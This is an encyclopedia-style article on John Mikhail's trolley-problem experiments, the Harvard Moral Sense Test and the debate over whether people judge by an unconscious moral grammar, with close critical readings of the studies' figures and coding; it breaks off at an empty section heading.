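# John Mikhail's trolley-problem experiments and the Moral Sense Test

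## The trolley puzzle and Mikhail's experiments at MIT, 1995 to 2002

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy. In its usual form, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and someone nearby can save them only by an act that kills one other person. Most people accept the killing in some versions and reject it in others, although the number of lives at stake is the same. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what, if anything, justifies the difference.

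In the mid-1990s John Mikhail, a graduate student in philosophy visiting the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two colleagues began giving trolley cases to ordinary people, recording their verdicts and examining the reasons they offered. People agreed far more on the verdicts than on the reasons. Mikhail concluded that people judge acts by rules they cannot state, much as they speak a language without being able to write its grammar. From 2003 a group at Harvard presented similar cases to thousands of visitors to a website, the Moral Sense Test.

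### Two cases, one sum

Philippa Foot, an Oxford philosopher, published the original version of the trolley puzzle in 1967, in an article on abortion. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one man on the other. Foot compared this driver with a judge facing a mob that will take bloody revenge on part of the community unless he produces a culprit. He can prevent this only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot expected readers to accept the driver steering toward the one man but to be appalled by the judge, and she asked why, since each would exchange one life for several.

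The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in the 1970s and gave the decision to a bystander at a switch instead of the driver. A driver who does nothing kills five people with his tram, while a bystander who does nothing lets them die. So if it is still all right for the bystander to turn the tram, the reason cannot be that he would otherwise have killed five people.

Psychologists have mostly worked with the pair of cases that Bartels (2008) describes. In the Bystander case, flipping a switch diverts a runaway train car from five railway workers onto a track where it will kill one. In the Footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the train's path, where his body will stop it. People tend to find the switch acceptable and the push wrong. Someone who counts only lives has to treat the two cases alike, so anyone who judges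 them differently has to explain which of their many other differences matters morally. The push, for example, is violent and at close quarters, endangers a man who was safe on the bridge, and uses him as a means of stopping the train.

### The principle of double effect

One old answer, the principle of double effect, relies on the last of those differences. It holds that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a greater good when it would not be as the means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may defend himself with force that kills his attacker, provided he intends only to save his own life and uses no more violence than he needs.

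Later Catholic writers turned this into a test. In the version that Joseph Mangan gave in 1949, someone may perform an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is in itself good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

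The Bystander case meets the conditions on the list. Throwing a switch is indifferent in itself, the bystander wants to save the five and does not want the one man dead, and saving five lives is a grave enough reason to risk being called callous about one. The third condition also holds, because the five are saved by the train leaving their track, which it does whether or not anyone is standing on the other one. The Footbridge case fails the third condition because the five survive as a result of the train hitting a man.

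A quick way to apply the distinction is to imagine each case without the one man. The bystander's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the man's death is a side effect. In the footbridge case there would be no plan without the man, so what happens to him is a means.

The principle excuses a harm that an agent foresees and regrets only if the good outweighs the harm. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a potentially lethal dose of opiates on the ground that death would be only a side effect. The principle also does not excuse someone who regrets pushing the man to save the five, because that person still uses him as a means.

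Critics of the doctrine of double effect have mainly attacked its distinction between means and side effects. A man who pushes another off a bridge might say that he needed only a heavy mass in front of the train and would have been glad if the victim had survived. On that description, the death is no more a means than it is in the switch case, so the doctrine can't explain why the two cases differ. In 1989 the American philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victim because that involvement serves the agent's purpose. The man who pushes does this, whether or not the death itself serves his purpose. Mikhail treated the blow, rather than the death, as the wrong. He called it battery, the legal term for intentional harmful or offensive contact with someone who has not consented.

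A more important worry for experiments is that people's moral verdicts affect how they describe a case. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call an outcome intentional when they think it is bad. If people call a death a means because they already condemn the act, then the distinction can't explain the condemnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the trolley cases have caused less controversy on this point than other cases. That seems fair, because whether the train would have stopped without the man is a fact about the story, which a reader can settle before judging anyone.

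None of this shows that the principle of double effect is correct. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, is among the consequentialists who regard the common reluctance to push as irrational. By 2008, Thomson herself had concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley either. Mikhail did not have to settle this dispute, because he was asking a psychological question, whether people judge as if they were applying something like the principle. They might do so even if it is mistaken and they have never heard of it.

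### Kohlberg's interviews and Rawls's comparison

Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading psychologist of morality in the decades before Mikhail's work, also used dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife, because the druggist charges ten times what it costs him to make. Kohlberg asked children and adults whether Heinz should steal it. His interviewers pressed for reasons, and he scored those reasons and gave little weight to the yes or no. A child who thought Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison scored low on a scale of six stages. So did a child who thought he should steal because he would get into trouble for letting his wife die. A respondent who reasoned from principles of justice that any society ought to respect scored near the top.

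A score from Kohlberg's interviews measures moral judgment only if the reasons people give resemble whatever produced their verdicts. If they don't, the interview measures skill at justification. Kohlberg's defenders could reply that he was studying reasoning, and that a verdict without a reason behind it is hardly a moral judgment yet. That reply defends his stages but doesn't explain where the verdicts come from.

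Mikhail found another model in the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls compared describing people's sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical, the task Noam Chomsky had set for linguistics. English speakers accept shortening "want to" in "Who do you wanna see?" but not in "Who do you wanna win the race?", though very few could state the rule that separates the two. Linguists therefore collect speakers' judgments about sentences, propose principles that would generate those judgments, and test the principles on new sentences. Rawls suggested that an adequate account of the sense of justice might likewise need principles that go well beyond the everyday precepts people cite. Mikhail wrote his doctoral dissertation at Cornell on this comparison, with Chomsky among his advisers, and finished it in 2000.

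By then he had already begun testing the idea in experiments. He presented a poster to the Cognitive Science Society with Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist who supervised him at MIT. In its one-page abstract, *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) applied Chomsky's three questions about language to morality: what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it and how they use it. They answered the first question by proposing that part of moral knowledge is a system of rules for telling permissible acts from impermissible ones. The rules apply to a person's mental representation of an act, which the abstract describes as a branching "act tree", and the wording of the story matters only so far as it changes that representation.

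Mikhail and colleagues broke with Kohlberg by distinguishing operative principles, which are at work when a person judges, from express principles, which the person puts into words when asked to justify or explain the judgment. They refused to assume that people know their operative principles, can discover them by introspection, or can describe them accurately. They expected the opposite, by analogy with grammar.

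They also proposed that some of these principles develop from an innate faculty, reasoning that if people have no conscious access to them, nobody can teach them explicitly. This inference goes much further beyond the evidence than the previous one. Children learn many things without explicit teaching, including accents and table manners, and an experiment on adults' verdicts can't by itself show whether a rule is innate or learned in this way.

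### What the MIT subjects said

In the appendix to *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Mikhail (2011) describes six of the trolley experiments that the three of them ran at MIT between 1995 and 1999. Lombrozo's (2009) list of trolley studies includes an earlier one, which Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen published in 1993. The MIT group's contribution was to work as linguists do, changing a small detail in the story and checking whether the verdict changed with it.

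The 1998 abstract covers three experiments with a total of 125 subjects, men and women aged 18 to 60. The researchers described various actions and asked whether each was morally permissible, rather than what the subject would do. Men and women largely gave the same verdicts, which matched the predictions based on the act trees. Their explanations varied widely. According to Mikhail and colleagues, subjects were "consistently incapable" of articulating the principles behind their judgments, and often seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were and how these shifted after a small change in the wording.

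That is a strong claim for a single page. The abstract gives no percentages and does not say what counted as articulating the principle. The size of the gap between judgment and explanation depends a good deal on that standard. If subjects had to state something like Mangan's third condition, nearly everyone outside a philosophy department would fail, but a lenient standard would pass anyone who said the man on the bridge was being used.

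In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, a 2017 talk at the University of Pennsylvania Law School, Mikhail showed the early result for the Bystander and Footbridge cases: N = 40, with a chi-square of 29.0 and p below .001. Chi-square measures how far a set of counts departs from what one would expect if the case made no difference to the answer. The result is far above the conventional threshold for a comparison of this size, which is about 3.8. If each case received twenty judgments, the usual formula yields 29.0 only when 19 people permit the switch and 2 permit the throw, or when the numbers are 18 and 1. Either way, three of the forty judgments went against the pattern.

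The same talk includes some of the subjects' comments. One subject wrote, "Very odd. I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario." This subject saw that the end result was the same and was intrigued about how to reconcile the answers. Another wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." A third was amazed that they would throw a switch to kill a person but would not throw a person.

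These remarks are stronger evidence than they may seem, because at least one of the writers had judged both cases, noticed the apparent inconsistency and let it stand, though it would have been easier to make the two answers agree. The writer of the third comment partly explains the difference by pointing to the throwing, but does not treat this as a justification, and also shifts from what is permissible to what he or she would do. Three comments picked for a talk can illustrate a finding but cannot show how common it was. That required collecting many explanations and scoring them by a fixed rule, as the Harvard group later did.

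### Six cases

Bystander and Footbridge differ in so many ways that the 80-point gap between them fits almost any theory. People might object to using a man as a means, to laying hands on him, or to drawing someone into a danger that wasn't his. Mikhail therefore built further cases to separate these possibilities. In all of them, a train is heading toward five men who cannot get off the track in time, and one other man will die if the agent acts. The agent has a different name in each case. Mikhail published the shares below in 2007 in *Universal Moral Grammar*, in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, and described the data as preliminary.

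| Agent and case | What the agent can do | What the case changes | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hank (Bystander) | Throw a switch that turns the train onto a side track, where it kills a man | Starting point: the death is a side effect | 90% |
| Ian (Footbridge) | Throw a man off a footbridge into the train's path | The man becomes the means, and Ian handles him bodily | 10% |
| Ned (Loop) | Throw a switch that sends the train into a man on a side track, whose body slows it | Keeps Hank's switch, but the plan now needs the man | 48% |
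| Oscar (Man-in-front) | Throw a switch that sends the train towards a heavy object, which slows it; a man is standing in front of the object | Same as Ned's case, except that the object does the work and the man is a side effect | 62% |
| Victor | Throw a switch that drops a man from a footbridge into the train's path | Same as Ian's case, without the bodily contact | 37% |
| Walter | Throw a switch that collapses a footbridge into the train's path; a man is standing on it | Same as Victor's case, except that the bridge does the work and the man is a side effect | 68% |

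The results follow the order that the principle of double effect predicts. A majority permits the act in the cases of Hank, Oscar and Walter, who kill as a side effect, but not in those of Ian, Ned and Victor, who need the man's body to stop or slow the train.

The comparison between Ned and Oscar is the most instructive in the table. Both men throw a switch that sends the train down a side track, where it kills a man. The stories differ only in what slows the train, which is the man in Ned's case and an object behind him in Oscar's. Neither Ned nor Oscar pushes anyone, so a theory that people recoil from physical violence cannot explain why respondents judged Oscar more favorably. Victor and Walter form a similar pair, with a switch and a man who falls from a bridge in each case, but the gap between them is wider, 31 points against 14.

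Neither gap comes near the 80 points between Hank and Ian, so something besides the distinction between means and side effects must be affecting people's judgments. Bodily contact is an obvious candidate, since Victor uses a switch to do what Ian does by hand, and the share of answers permitting his act is 27 points higher. Oscar's result is harder to explain. He kills as a side effect, just as Hank does, but the share permitting his act is 28 points lower. Mangan's four conditions don't account for the difference. Perhaps some subjects did not distinguish the man from the object, or suspected that the man would also help slow the train. A finer description of the six acts might also explain the difference, and Mikhail later offered one in terms of battery.

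The 48% figure for Ned is also hard to explain by the principle of double effect, which implies that his act is wrong for the same reason as Ian's. About half of the participants disagreed. Thomson, who invented the looping track in the 1980s, would have sided with them. She thought it absurd that a few extra feet of rail behind the man could turn a permissible act into a forbidden one, and philosophers have used the case ever since as a counterexample to the principle. The even split doesn't prove her right, but it fits poorly with the idea of a rule that everyone shares and applies in the same way. The agreement that the 1998 abstract describes is very strong for Hank and Ian but weak for Ned.

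The reliability of the smaller differences depends on how many people judged each case. If separate groups judged each case, a 31-point difference, like the one between Victor and Walter, would be statistically significant by the conventional standard with about twenty people per case. The 14-point difference between Ned and Oscar would require nearly a hundred per case.

The experiments took years to reach most readers. In the spring of 2002 Mikhail, by then at Stanford Law School, summarised them in a 92-page manuscript that formed part of his law degree thesis. A revised version circulated as a working paper and went online in July 2005. By then the Harvard website had been running for two years and had enough visitors to test the Ned and Oscar cases on a far larger sample.

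## The Moral Sense Test, 2003 to 2007: what people judged and what they could explain

In August 2003 the Harvard psychologist Marc Hauser, who left the university in 2011 after findings of misconduct in other research, opened a website called the Moral Sense Test. Visitors gave some personal details and then judged a few moral dilemmas, which took about ten minutes. Hauser announced the site on Edge in *The Moral Sense Test* (2003), asking readers to take the test and tell friends and colleagues of all ages about it. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) reported in *Reviving Rawls’s Linguistic Analogy* that the site had over 30,000 visitors from 120 countries in its first year.

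Visitors could read in the site's introduction that its makers believed most moral intuitions are unconscious, involuntary and universal, and come "like reflexes". Yet in the Moral Sense Test's *Frequently asked questions*, the team said it was withholding its results because anyone who knew the hypothesis might answer differently. The introduction didn't mention any killings, so it can hardly have taught people which ones to permit, but it may have made some of them readier to write "gut feeling" when the researchers asked for a reason.

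### Denise, Frank, Ned and Oscar

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) analysed the answers of about 5,000 people who visited the Moral Sense Test website between September 2003 and January 2004. Mikhail was one of its five authors. The site gave each visitor three dilemmas and one control question, drawn at random from a pool of 19 scenarios and shown in random order. Each scenario had its own page and ended by asking whether the act was morally permissible.

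The control questions had obvious answers. In one, a doctor with an unlimited supply of a drug can cure a dying patient with a small dose. In the other, a driver can steer away from five workers onto an empty track. The researchers excluded the 2.7% of people who got a control question wrong, and another six people who answered a dilemma in under four seconds. For the main comparisons, they used only the first scenario each person judged, because someone who has just approved of one killing may approve of the next to be consistent.

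In the Bystander case, Denise is a passenger on a train whose driver has fainted, and 89% of people said that she may turn the train. In the Footbridge case, 11% said that Frank may shove a man off the bridge. The difference between the cases, based on 2,646 people, has an effect size, w, of 0.78. For two cases with two possible answers, w is calculated by dividing chi-square by the number of people and taking the square root. It ranges from 0, if both cases drew the same answers, to 1, if everyone permitted Denise's act and nobody permitted Frank's. The MIT experiments had produced 90% and 10%, so moving the cases from paper to the web made almost no difference.

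We can't tell from the gap which principle people apply, because the two cases differ in many ways. Hauser and colleagues also used Mikhail's closely matched pair of cases to isolate double effect. Ned needs the train to hit a man, while Oscar needs it to hit a heavy object that has a man in front of it.

Of the 2,612 people who judged one of these cases first, 72% permitted Oscar's act and 56% permitted Ned's. With so many people, the 16-point gap is not plausibly due to chance. But the effect size is small (w = 0.17), and the gap is about a fifth of the one between Denise and Frank. Most people permitted Ned's act, which the principle of double effect forbids. Given these percentages, between 16% and 44% of people would permit Oscar's act and forbid Ned's. Hauser and colleagues concluded that subjects make use of the principle "as a group", which could be true even if most of them ignored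 it.

Even the 16 points may not all be due to double effect. The paper describes the two stories as identical apart from the critical difference, but the full texts in its appendix differ in other ways. Oscar's driver has fainted, and his train is "rushing" toward the five men, too fast for them to escape. Ned's driver has slammed on brakes that don't work and, as far as the reader knows, is still awake. Ned's story also introduces the victim with the odd remark that "the heavy object is a man". The more urgent emergency in Oscar's case might make people readier to accept a death, and these data can't separate its influence from that of double effect. Small differences in wording could explain part of a 16-point gap, though hardly a gap of 78 points.

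Only 5.8% of the visitors who judged both Ned and Oscar in one session gave different answers. Hauser and colleagues thought that people repeated themselves because the stories looked so alike. That may be right, but people who see both stories are also in the best position to notice the difference, and nearly all of these visitors either missed it or thought it didn't matter. The contrast between Denise and Frank held up much better when people judged both, since hundreds gave opposite verdicts and left both unchanged.

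### How far the agreement reached

Hauser and colleagues then checked whether the pattern held across different kinds of visitors. The gap between judgments of Denise and Frank is so large that a sample of 22 people is enough to detect it 95% of the time, so they defined 33 groups of at least that size by sex, age, education, religion, ethnicity, nationality and exposure to moral philosophy. In every group, and in three smaller ones, significantly more people permitted Denise's act than Frank's.

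The published figures for particular groups contain errors and need checking before use. The table lists 9,183 white participants in a sample of 2,646. It also has 90% of men permitting Frank's shove, which is impossible if only 11% of the whole sample did, so the true figure is presumably 9%. The same 90% appears for the 20 Muslims in the sample, and here the correct figure can be reconstructed as 9%. If 7 of 9 permitted Denise's act and 1 of 11 permitted Frank's, the usual formula yields the table's p-value of .001.

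The sample can't show that people agree across cultures. Of those who judged Denise or Frank, 84% were American, and only 31 were Brazilian and 24 Indian. All of them could read English and had found a Harvard website. Judgments also varied between groups. Among Americans, 90% permitted Denise's act and 10% permitted Frank's, compared with 82% and 29% among Brazilians. The sample included 18 American Indians and Alaska Natives, and only 40% of those who judged Denise permitted her act. These groups are too small to establish whether they differ from other Americans or from each other.

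The philosopher Jesse Prinz made a related complaint in a commentary on the 2008 chapter. In it, Hauser and colleagues listed 18 countries in which they had compared judgments of Denise and Frank, but gave no percentages for any of them. In Ireland, which had 16 respondents, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

There is even less evidence for Ned and Oscar. A group needed 391 people to have the same chance of detecting a gap this small. Eleven groups were large enough and five more came close. All sixteen showed the gap, but none was a nationality or an ethnic group other than the white American majority. The only evidence of agreement between nations therefore comes from Denise and Frank, the pair that doesn't isolate double effect.

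The published figures also suggest that philosophical training made a difference. Among people who had studied moral philosophy, 78% permitted Oscar's act and 53% permitted Ned's, a gap of 25 points. Among those who had not, the gap was 13 points. If half of each group judged each case, chance would produce a difference this large between the two gaps only about one time in a hundred. Hauser and colleagues found no significant effect of training, but they looked for it among people who had judged both cases in one session, almost none of whom judged them differently. The contrast may be an accident, since there were so many groups to compare, but it is also what one would expect if some visitors had learned about the principle of double effect in a class. Cushman and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel later took up the comparison in a survey, and Holbo (2008) recruited readers of his blog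 for it in *The Moral Sense Test*.

Rebecca Saxe, a cognitive scientist, questioned the sample early on in the Boston Review. She wrote that people with internet access and computer skills have probably had a good deal of contact with Western culture, that a voluntary test of morality attracts people already interested in the subject, and that nobody supervises them as they take it. She also said that over two thirds of participants had studied moral cognition or moral philosophy, though in the published figures for the Denise and Frank scenarios, only 21% had been exposed to moral philosophy.

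Saxe also doubted that the agreement would extend beyond trolley cases. She described a dilemma about Mike, a best man who can deliver the wedding rings on time only by stealing a stranger's bus ticket. Most Americans say he shouldn't take it, while 85% of adults in Mysore, in southern India, say he should.

The 2007 paper limited its claim to "the limited range of our sample population". Hauser was less careful in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette, where he presented the responses as remarkably consistent regardless of age, gender, religion or cultural background. To reach people beyond the web, his group began working with Frank Marlowe to test the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, using stampeding elephants in place of trains. Marlowe's preliminary data looked similar to the answers from the website.

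### The reasons people gave

After the last scenario, visitors saw two of their cases again, with the answers they had given, and could write up to 150 words justifying those answers. The researchers wanted to know how people who had permitted Denise's act and rejected Frank's would explain the difference. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two cases and based the verdicts on it. This standard was generous, since a person could meet it by writing that Frank pushes a man while Denise turns a train, without mentioning means and side effects.

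Co-author Liane Young coded the answers of 597 people. She set aside 267 because they were blank or added something to the story, such as that a man's body can't stop a train or that the five would hear it coming. Of the other 330 people, 30% gave a sufficient justification. Some of the rest admitted that they couldn't explain their answers. Others wrote that death was inevitable in one case but not in the other, without saying why, or defended Denise by counting lives and then condemned Frank because killing is wrong. Among people who had read moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient justification, compared with 27% of those who had not.

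Whether some answers count as failures depends on how one reads them. Someone who writes that Denise saves five people and that killing is wrong may mean that Frank kills a man and Denise does not, which would be a reason for judging them differently. Hauser and colleagues conceded this in a note to their 2008 chapter, describing the analysis as "only at the crudest stage" and giving much the same example. No one outside the team checked the coding. Young and Cushman both coded a trial set of 29 answers and agreed on 25, and Young then coded the full set alone.

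The discarded answers make up 45% of the total. Counting all 267 as insufficient would lower the share of sufficient justifications from 30% to 17%, and counting them all as sufficient would raise it to 61%. The second figure is far too high, since some of the answers were blank. Even on that count, nearly four in ten of those who had judged Denise and Frank differently couldn't name a single difference between the cases and base their verdicts on it.

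An added assumption is not obviously a reason to disqualify an answer. Someone who doubts that a man can stop a train has a good reason to reject pushing him, and has stated it. The researchers suspected, though, that people invented most of these assumptions afterwards because they couldn't otherwise explain their judgments.

Hauser and colleagues used a different procedure for the Ned and Oscar cases, because so few people had judged them differently in one session. They wrote to people who had judged only one of the two cases and had answered in line with the principle of double effect, by either permitting Oscar's act or rejecting Ned's. Of these people, 207 judged the other case, on average 20 weeks after their first answer, and 68 of the 207 both permitted Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. Young and Cushman each coded the explanations and discarded any that either of them thought contained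 an added assumption. That left 23 people, of whom 3 gave a sufficient justification.

The researchers called the mismatch between judgment and justification most striking in this pair. The 13% figure is low, but it is only 3 people out of 23. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 34%, and it doesn't account for the 45 explanations the coders discarded. The long delay creates another problem. Someone who is unsure about such cases may say yes in October and no in March without applying any principle, and will then struggle to explain the difference. To find out how often this happened, the researchers could have asked some people to judge Ned's case twice. They could also have contacted those whose first answer went against the principle and counted how many changed their minds in the opposite direction.

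Unpaid volunteers at the end of a web survey may also not try very hard. Hauser and colleagues replied that visitors had as much time as they needed, but that doesn't show they made an effort. A second study on the same website addresses this concern better.

### Three principles compared

Cushman, Young and Hauser published this second study, *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, in 2006, before the older Denise and Frank data appeared in print. They tested three principles. Under the action principle, harming someone by acting is worse than doing equal harm by failing to act. Under the intention principle, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. Under the contact principle, harm is worse if the agent touches the victim.

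The researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed on one principle at a time. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Three other stories were each paired with Evan's. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever that would prevent it, which tests the action principle. Frank pushes the man by hand, which tests the contact principle. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it, which tests the intention principle.

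There were 18 such pairs, six for each principle. The 332 subjects, a quarter of whom had some formal education in moral philosophy, rated each story on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The predicted difference was significant in 17 pairs. Ratings in the remaining pair, which tested contact, differed in the predicted direction, but not significantly. Most of the intention effects were small, as with Ned and Oscar, and in four of the six intention pairs the average ratings differed by 0.3 points or less.

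Subjects then explained up to five of the pairs they had judged in line with a principle. After dropping 65 unusable answers, the researchers coded 526. This time they kept answers that added assumptions and counted them as "alternative explanations", along with claims of having clicked the wrong button. An answer could fall into more than one column of the table.

| Principle | Sufficient justification | Unsure how to justify | Denied any moral difference | Alternative explanation |
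|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Contact | 60% | 4% | 13% | 32% |
| Intention | 32% | 22% | 17% | 29% |

The coders were again insiders. Cushman and a colleague who knew the research coded the answers, and Young broke ties. But they agreed well on which answers were sufficient, with a kappa of 0.77 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Kappa was only 0.32 for a category of failed explanations that the table leaves out.

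Under the same conditions, people could usually say why an act seemed worse than an omission, but not why a means seemed worse than a side effect, so laziness can't easily explain these results. The contrast remained when Cushman and colleagues controlled for the size of the difference in ratings, so it wasn't just that people find large differences easier to explain.

The study also supports the suspicion that people make up some of their added assumptions. Several stories, including Evan's, appeared in pairs testing more than one principle, so the intention stories were not especially confusing. But people offered alternative explanations for 9% of all the intention and contact pairs they had judged, compared with 5% of the action pairs. If many of these explanations were made up, then many of the 267 discarded answers about Denise and Frank were also failed justifications, and the true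 share of sufficient justifications is below 30%. But some people surely did doubt that a man can stop a train, and the difference between 9% and 5% is too small to show how many.

People often stated the contact principle and then rejected it. One subject, who had judged pulling a line less harshly than pushing a man, wrote that "that view is hard to justify now". Cushman and colleagues thought that such people had judged by intuition and worked out the principle only when they had to explain themselves. The same could be true of people who cited the action principle, since being able to state a principle afterwards doesn't prove that one reasoned from it. Cushman and colleagues acknowledged that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at demonstrating it.

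In the 2006 results, most people could state the action principle but not the intention principle, which narrows the claim that people judge by principles they cannot state. About a third did give a sufficient justification for the intention principle, which is hard to reconcile with the 1998 report that subjects were "consistently incapable" of articulating their principles. The failures don't necessarily show that the rule is inaccessible to consciousness. A reader can easily see whether someone pulled a lever or touched the victim, but has to think through how the plan works to tell a means from a side effect. Cushman and colleagues themselves suggested that the intention principle may depend on less noticeable features than the contact principle does.

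They concluded that more than one system produces moral judgments, whereas Mikhail had proposed a single mechanism that analyses acts much as the mind analyses the syntax of sentences. Cushman and Young (2011) later argued that the three distinctions are not specifically moral at all. On their account, the distinctions affect what people think caused a harm and whether they think someone intended it, and these beliefs then influence their moral judgments.

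## The argument for a moral grammar and the replies to it, from 2007

Mikhail set out his theory in *Universal Moral Grammar*, the 2007 article that also reported his six trolley cases. He argued that people judge acts by applying unconscious rules, and that some of these rules are innate. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second, as several of his critics more or less do.

### From verdicts to rules

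Mikhail's first argument starts from the novelty of the cases. Hardly anyone who read about Ned or Oscar had ever thought about a man and a heavy object on a side track, so readers can't have been recalling a verdict they had learned. Yet their answers followed a pattern. The verdicts also vary with whether a death is a means or a side effect, though the stories never label it as either. Mikhail infers that people convert each story into a mental representation of the act that includes such properties, and then apply rules to the representation. Since most people can't state the rules, he concludes that the rules work unconsciously.

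Hauser and colleagues compared this kind of knowledge to that of a baseball player who runs to where a fly ball will land but could not write the equation for its path. They thought the player's brain must be doing the computations that get him there. But experiments on fielders in the 1990s suggested that players run so that the ball seems to move along a straight line, which takes them to the right place without their working out where it will land. A player's movements can fit an equation that his brain never uses, and people's verdicts could likewise fit the principle of double effect without their applying it. Their inability to state the principle doesn't settle whether they use it, because they would probably be unable to state it either way.

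The psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob replied to Mikhail in the same journal in 2007. They doubted that moral judgment is structured like a grammar and thought concepts from linguistics were of limited use for studying it. To answer such doubts, Mikhail needed a definite set of rules that would predict the verdict in each case.

### Two act trees

Mikhail's central rule prohibits battery. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) took his definition from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. In its simpler form, a harmful battery requires an act, an intention to bring about a harmful or offensive contact with someone, and a harmful contact that results. Consent and legal privilege (such as self-defence) are then considered as defences. Mikhail had earlier defined battery as contact that is neither permitted nor privileged, but came to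 think this incomplete because it left out the harm and the need for a voluntary act.

The revision also avoids circularity. People are trying to judge whether Hank is entitled to send a train into a man. If a contact counts as battery only when the agent has no such entitlement, calling it battery assumes the answer.

Mikhail's second rule is the principle of double effect, which can excuse a battery that is only a side effect. His version resembles Mangan's but also requires that the agent have no morally better option.

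A reader cannot apply either rule to the story as told. In the Bystander case, the reader first has to put the events in order, work out which caused which, count the survival of the five as good and the death of the one as bad, and decide what Hank is trying to do. Mikhail supposes that people presume Hank intends the good effect and the man has not agreed to be hit. The result is an act tree, whose main line runs from what the agent does to what he is trying to achieve.

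| Case | Main line | Side branch |
|---|---|---|
| Hank (Bystander) | Throws the switch → turns the train → saves the five | Turning the train makes it hit the man (battery) → the man dies |
| Ian (Footbridge) | Throws the man (battery) → makes the train hit him (battery) → stops the train → saves the five | The man dies |

Hank commits a battery, which is wrong unless something excuses it. The principle of double effect excuses it because the battery lies on a side branch, five lives outweigh one, and the only alternative is to let the five die. Ian's batteries lie on the main line, so the principle cannot excuse them. The death lies on a side branch in both trees, so the different verdicts depend on Mikhail's choice to treat the blow rather than the death as the wrong.

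Mikhail explains the order of the six cases by the number of batteries and their position in the tree. Ian, whose act the fewest people judged permissible, uses both his hands and the train against his victim. Ned and Victor touch nobody, but each needs the train to hit a man. Victor also drops his victim off a bridge, and if that counts as a further trespass, he belongs between Ian and Ned, where the respondents put him. Hank's only battery is a side effect.

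Oscar and Walter complicate the account, because their batteries are also side effects, yet they received far less approval than Hank. One possible reason is that people are less willing to excuse a harm that comes before the rescue. Oscar's train hits the man before it reaches the object that slows it, and Walter's victim falls with the bridge. By the time the train hits Hank's victim, the five are already out of danger.

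But the principle of double effect doesn't refer to timing, and it forbids an act that uses even one battery as a means. Counting and ordering the batteries fits the results better because it adds assumptions, and with six cases, few are left to test them. The rules also sort acts only into permissible and forbidden, so they don't explain why Ned's act divides people almost evenly, unless people build different trees for it or give the same tree different weight.

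### Testing the trees

If people represent acts in this way, their descriptions of those acts should reflect it. It is natural to say that Ian threw a man off the bridge in order to stop the train, but odd to say that Hank hit a man in order to save five others. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) developed linguistic probes to test hypotheses about act trees. In the first of their six studies, the answers supported the trees they had drawn for two classic dilemmas, but there were also results the trees had not predicted. They looked for explanations in the next three studies and applied the method to a less familiar case in the fifth. Based on the sixth, they argued that their method captures people's representations better than a rival approach.

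This supports the first half of Mikhail's theory, the claim about representations. It doesn't test the rules, since someone might see that Ian uses his victim and Hank does not, but still judge the two acts on some other basis.

Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) tested the presumption of good intentions in a separate article, *Presumed Innocent?*. They gave each of 180 paid online participants one of three versions of the Bystander case, and excluded 11 who failed an attention check. They asked whether Hank's act was permissible and whether he threw the switch to save the five or to kill the one.

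| What the story reveals about Hank's aim | Answered that he acted to save the five | Judged the act permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 60 (98%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| He means to save the five | 53 of 54 (98%) | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| He means to kill the one | 18 of 55 (33%) | 27 of 55 (49%) |

People who learned nothing about Hank's aim answered much like those who learned that it was good, as Mikhail had predicted. But they could have inferred a good aim from the number of people saved, because if Hank had wanted deaths, he could have left the switch alone and let five people die. Levine and colleagues designed a second experiment to address this problem, in which throwing the switch saves one man and kills five. They concluded from the whole series of experiments, which included preschool children, that people do presume good intentions.

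The bottom row is hard for the moral grammar to explain. If Hank turns the train to kill the man, the battery moves to the main line, and the act is no longer permissible under the principle of double effect. Half of the participants still permitted it. Some participants evidently didn't believe the story, since 18 answered that Hank wanted to save the five. But even if all 18 permitted the act, so did at least 9 of the 37 who thought he wanted to kill the man. Perhaps they were judging whether anyone in Hank's position may throw the switch, whatever his reasons. That would be a sensible reading of the question, but it would make the agent's actual intention matter less than Mikhail's rules require.

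### Emotion or computation

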